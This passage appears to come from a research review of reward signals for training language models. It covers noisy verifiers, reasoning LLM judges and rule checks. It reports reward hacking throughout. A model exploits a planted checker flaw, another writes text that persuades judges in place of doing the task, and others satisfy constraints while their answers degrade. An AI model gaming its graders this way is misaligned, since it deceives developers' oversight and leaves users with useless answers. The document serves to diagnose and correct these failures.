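When J is above zero, training can tolerate a lot of random error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained a model on programming tasks with errors added at various rates. The model's best average test reward was 0.892 with 5% false fails and 5% false passes, and 0.851 with 40% of each (J = 0.2). These are the best scores from runs with a single random seed, so small differences mean little. Tolerance also varies by model. In the survey by Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76% on MATH-500 when trained without errors and 72% when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, but Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

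Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error matters more than its rate, because a model can learn to produce whatever feature of a response causes a systematic error but can't learn to trigger a random one. In one experiment they describe, researchers planted a flaw in an arithmetic checker so that it passed any response containing a certain word. The model's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because correct answers earned more reward. A flaw is dangerous if the model already triggers it occasionally and doing so earns more reward than an honest attempt.

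A verifier can look accurate on a labelled set and still fail as a source of rewards, as one did in Huang and colleagues' maths experiments. A flaw that affects one response in 1,000 hardly changes measured accuracy, but training can make that kind of response the model's usual answer.

### Reasoning judges as a source of rewards

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether judges that reason before grading give better rewards on open-ended tasks. (This is a different group from the one behind CompassVerifier.) They had a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9 as the "gold-standard" judge, then trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of the smaller models gave a score immediately. Others were trained first to imitate the stronger judge's written reasoning and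 then to predict its scores.

Each small judge supplied the rewards for training models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout, gpt-oss-120b also graded the trained models on 1,000 new prompts. The table gives each small judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa, but suitable for numerical scores, and here multiplied by 100):

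| Judge that supplied the rewards | Agreement with the stronger judge | Trained models' final scores from the stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Almost all the trained models ended with nearly the highest possible reward from their own judge. But when that judge was a non-reasoning model, scores from the stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, eventually fell. Using a larger non-reasoning judge only delayed the fall. Agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary responses didn't predict which judges would have this problem, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed with it slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge did.

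Liu and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 8B model trained with the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had learned to avoid the task and write text that persuaded judges to give it a high score. All 100 outputs they inspected used this strategy, so the high scores didn't show that reasoning judges had solved the problem. Revising the stronger judge's prompt to target the strategy didn't help.

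The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with different prompts, where GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses. The small model scored 89.6% on creative writing, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and o3 (92.4%), but only 39.1% on difficult general prompts. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared responses in pairs, learned a related strategy and scored 86.2% on those general prompts, almost the same as o3.

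The experiment therefore showed that training with reasoning judges can raise a model's scores from a stronger judge, but not that it makes the model better. The stronger judge wasn't an independent check, because the small reasoning judges were trained on its reasoning and may have learned to miss the same flaws. That overlap would also explain why the reasoning judge trained without the imitation stage failed. Liu and colleagues instead suggest that the reasoning gave more detailed supervision, and their results fit both explanations. The scores improved slowly before rising sharply at around 700 to 1,000 steps. Some of the slow improvement may have been real, but only human grading of those earlier versions could confirm it.

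The result also affects how developers monitor training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends grading the model every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family, and tracking the gap between their scores. A growing gap is a useful warning and would have revealed the problem with the non-reasoning judges here. But with the reasoning judges, both scores were high while the outputs were useless. *Rubric Dropout* cautions that the stronger judge isn't ground truth, so people still need to read some outputs.

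### What rule checks reward

Rule checks have a clear advantage as rewards because a word count doesn't depend on how persuasive the text is. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for an essay of at least 350 words, and the response contains persuasive text but no essay. A rule check would have failed this response if an extractor had first correctly returned nothing, but a word counter run over the whole response might have passed it because the persuasive text is long. In VerIF's training experiment, adding rule checks to a judge also improved IFEval scores.

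But a model trained on rule checks learns to satisfy those checks, and may not get better at meeting other requirements. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of checkable requirements and did much worse on new ones. It introduced IFBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar requirements, which is unrelated to the response pairs of the same name used to test VerIF's graders. However, Peng and colleagues saw clear gains on most kinds of IFEval instruction, including some that their training data didn't cover. The exceptions were instructions about the response's language and its opening and closing words.

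More seriously, a response can satisfy every check without answering the request. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, the user's request comes with a requirement to include exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied with little more than five numbers. The response passed the rule check, but three judge models gave it an average of 2.00 out of 10 for quality. Without the requirement, DeepSeek's answer scored 9.33.

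Training on the checks makes such responses more common. The researchers trained small models in five configurations with rewards from rule checks alone. On average, the constraint score on IFBench rose from 27.0 to 44.9, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol, which graded the quality, is also fallible, but it supplied none of the rewards, so the models could not learn its weaknesses during training.

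Their remedy, called CALIF, uses the starting model as a rough guide to whether a response still answers the request. Before training, that model answers each prompt twice, once with the added requirements and once without. The researchers then calculate how likely it finds each answer given the request alone, averaged over the answer's tokens. These two values set a lower and an upper limit, and the reward during training depends on where a new response falls:

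- Below the lower limit, it earns only the reward from the rule checks.
- Between the limits, it earns a bonus of 0.1 if it passed at least one check.
- Above the upper limit, it earns nothing.

The upper limit is needed because models rewarded for likelihood without one wrote repetitive, predictable text. With CALIF, average quality stayed at 4.59, but the constraint score rose only to 34.6, a gain less than half as large as that from rule checks alone.

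ComplexBench shows where the losses from training on rule checks occur. These are the scores of Qwen3 1.7B, without its long reasoning mode, by type of requirement:

| Type of requirement | Before training | Rule checks alone | With CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords and wording | 57.5 | 49.7 | 58.6 |
| Meaning, such as topic and tone | 53.6 | 47.4 | 56.3 |
| General usefulness | 51.1 | 40.9 | 51.7 |
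| Format | 50.7 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

The model trained with rule checks alone got clearly worse on every type except format, the type closest to the requirements used in training. With the reasoning mode on, its format score rose by 3.6 points and its general usefulness score fell by 4.0.

A judge can check some of the requirements that the rules miss, but the list of requirements may still omit something important. In a medical training run in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges of the same class preferred the original model on 78.4%. Training had improved what the rubric listed but worsened other qualities, such as precision, relevance and brevity.
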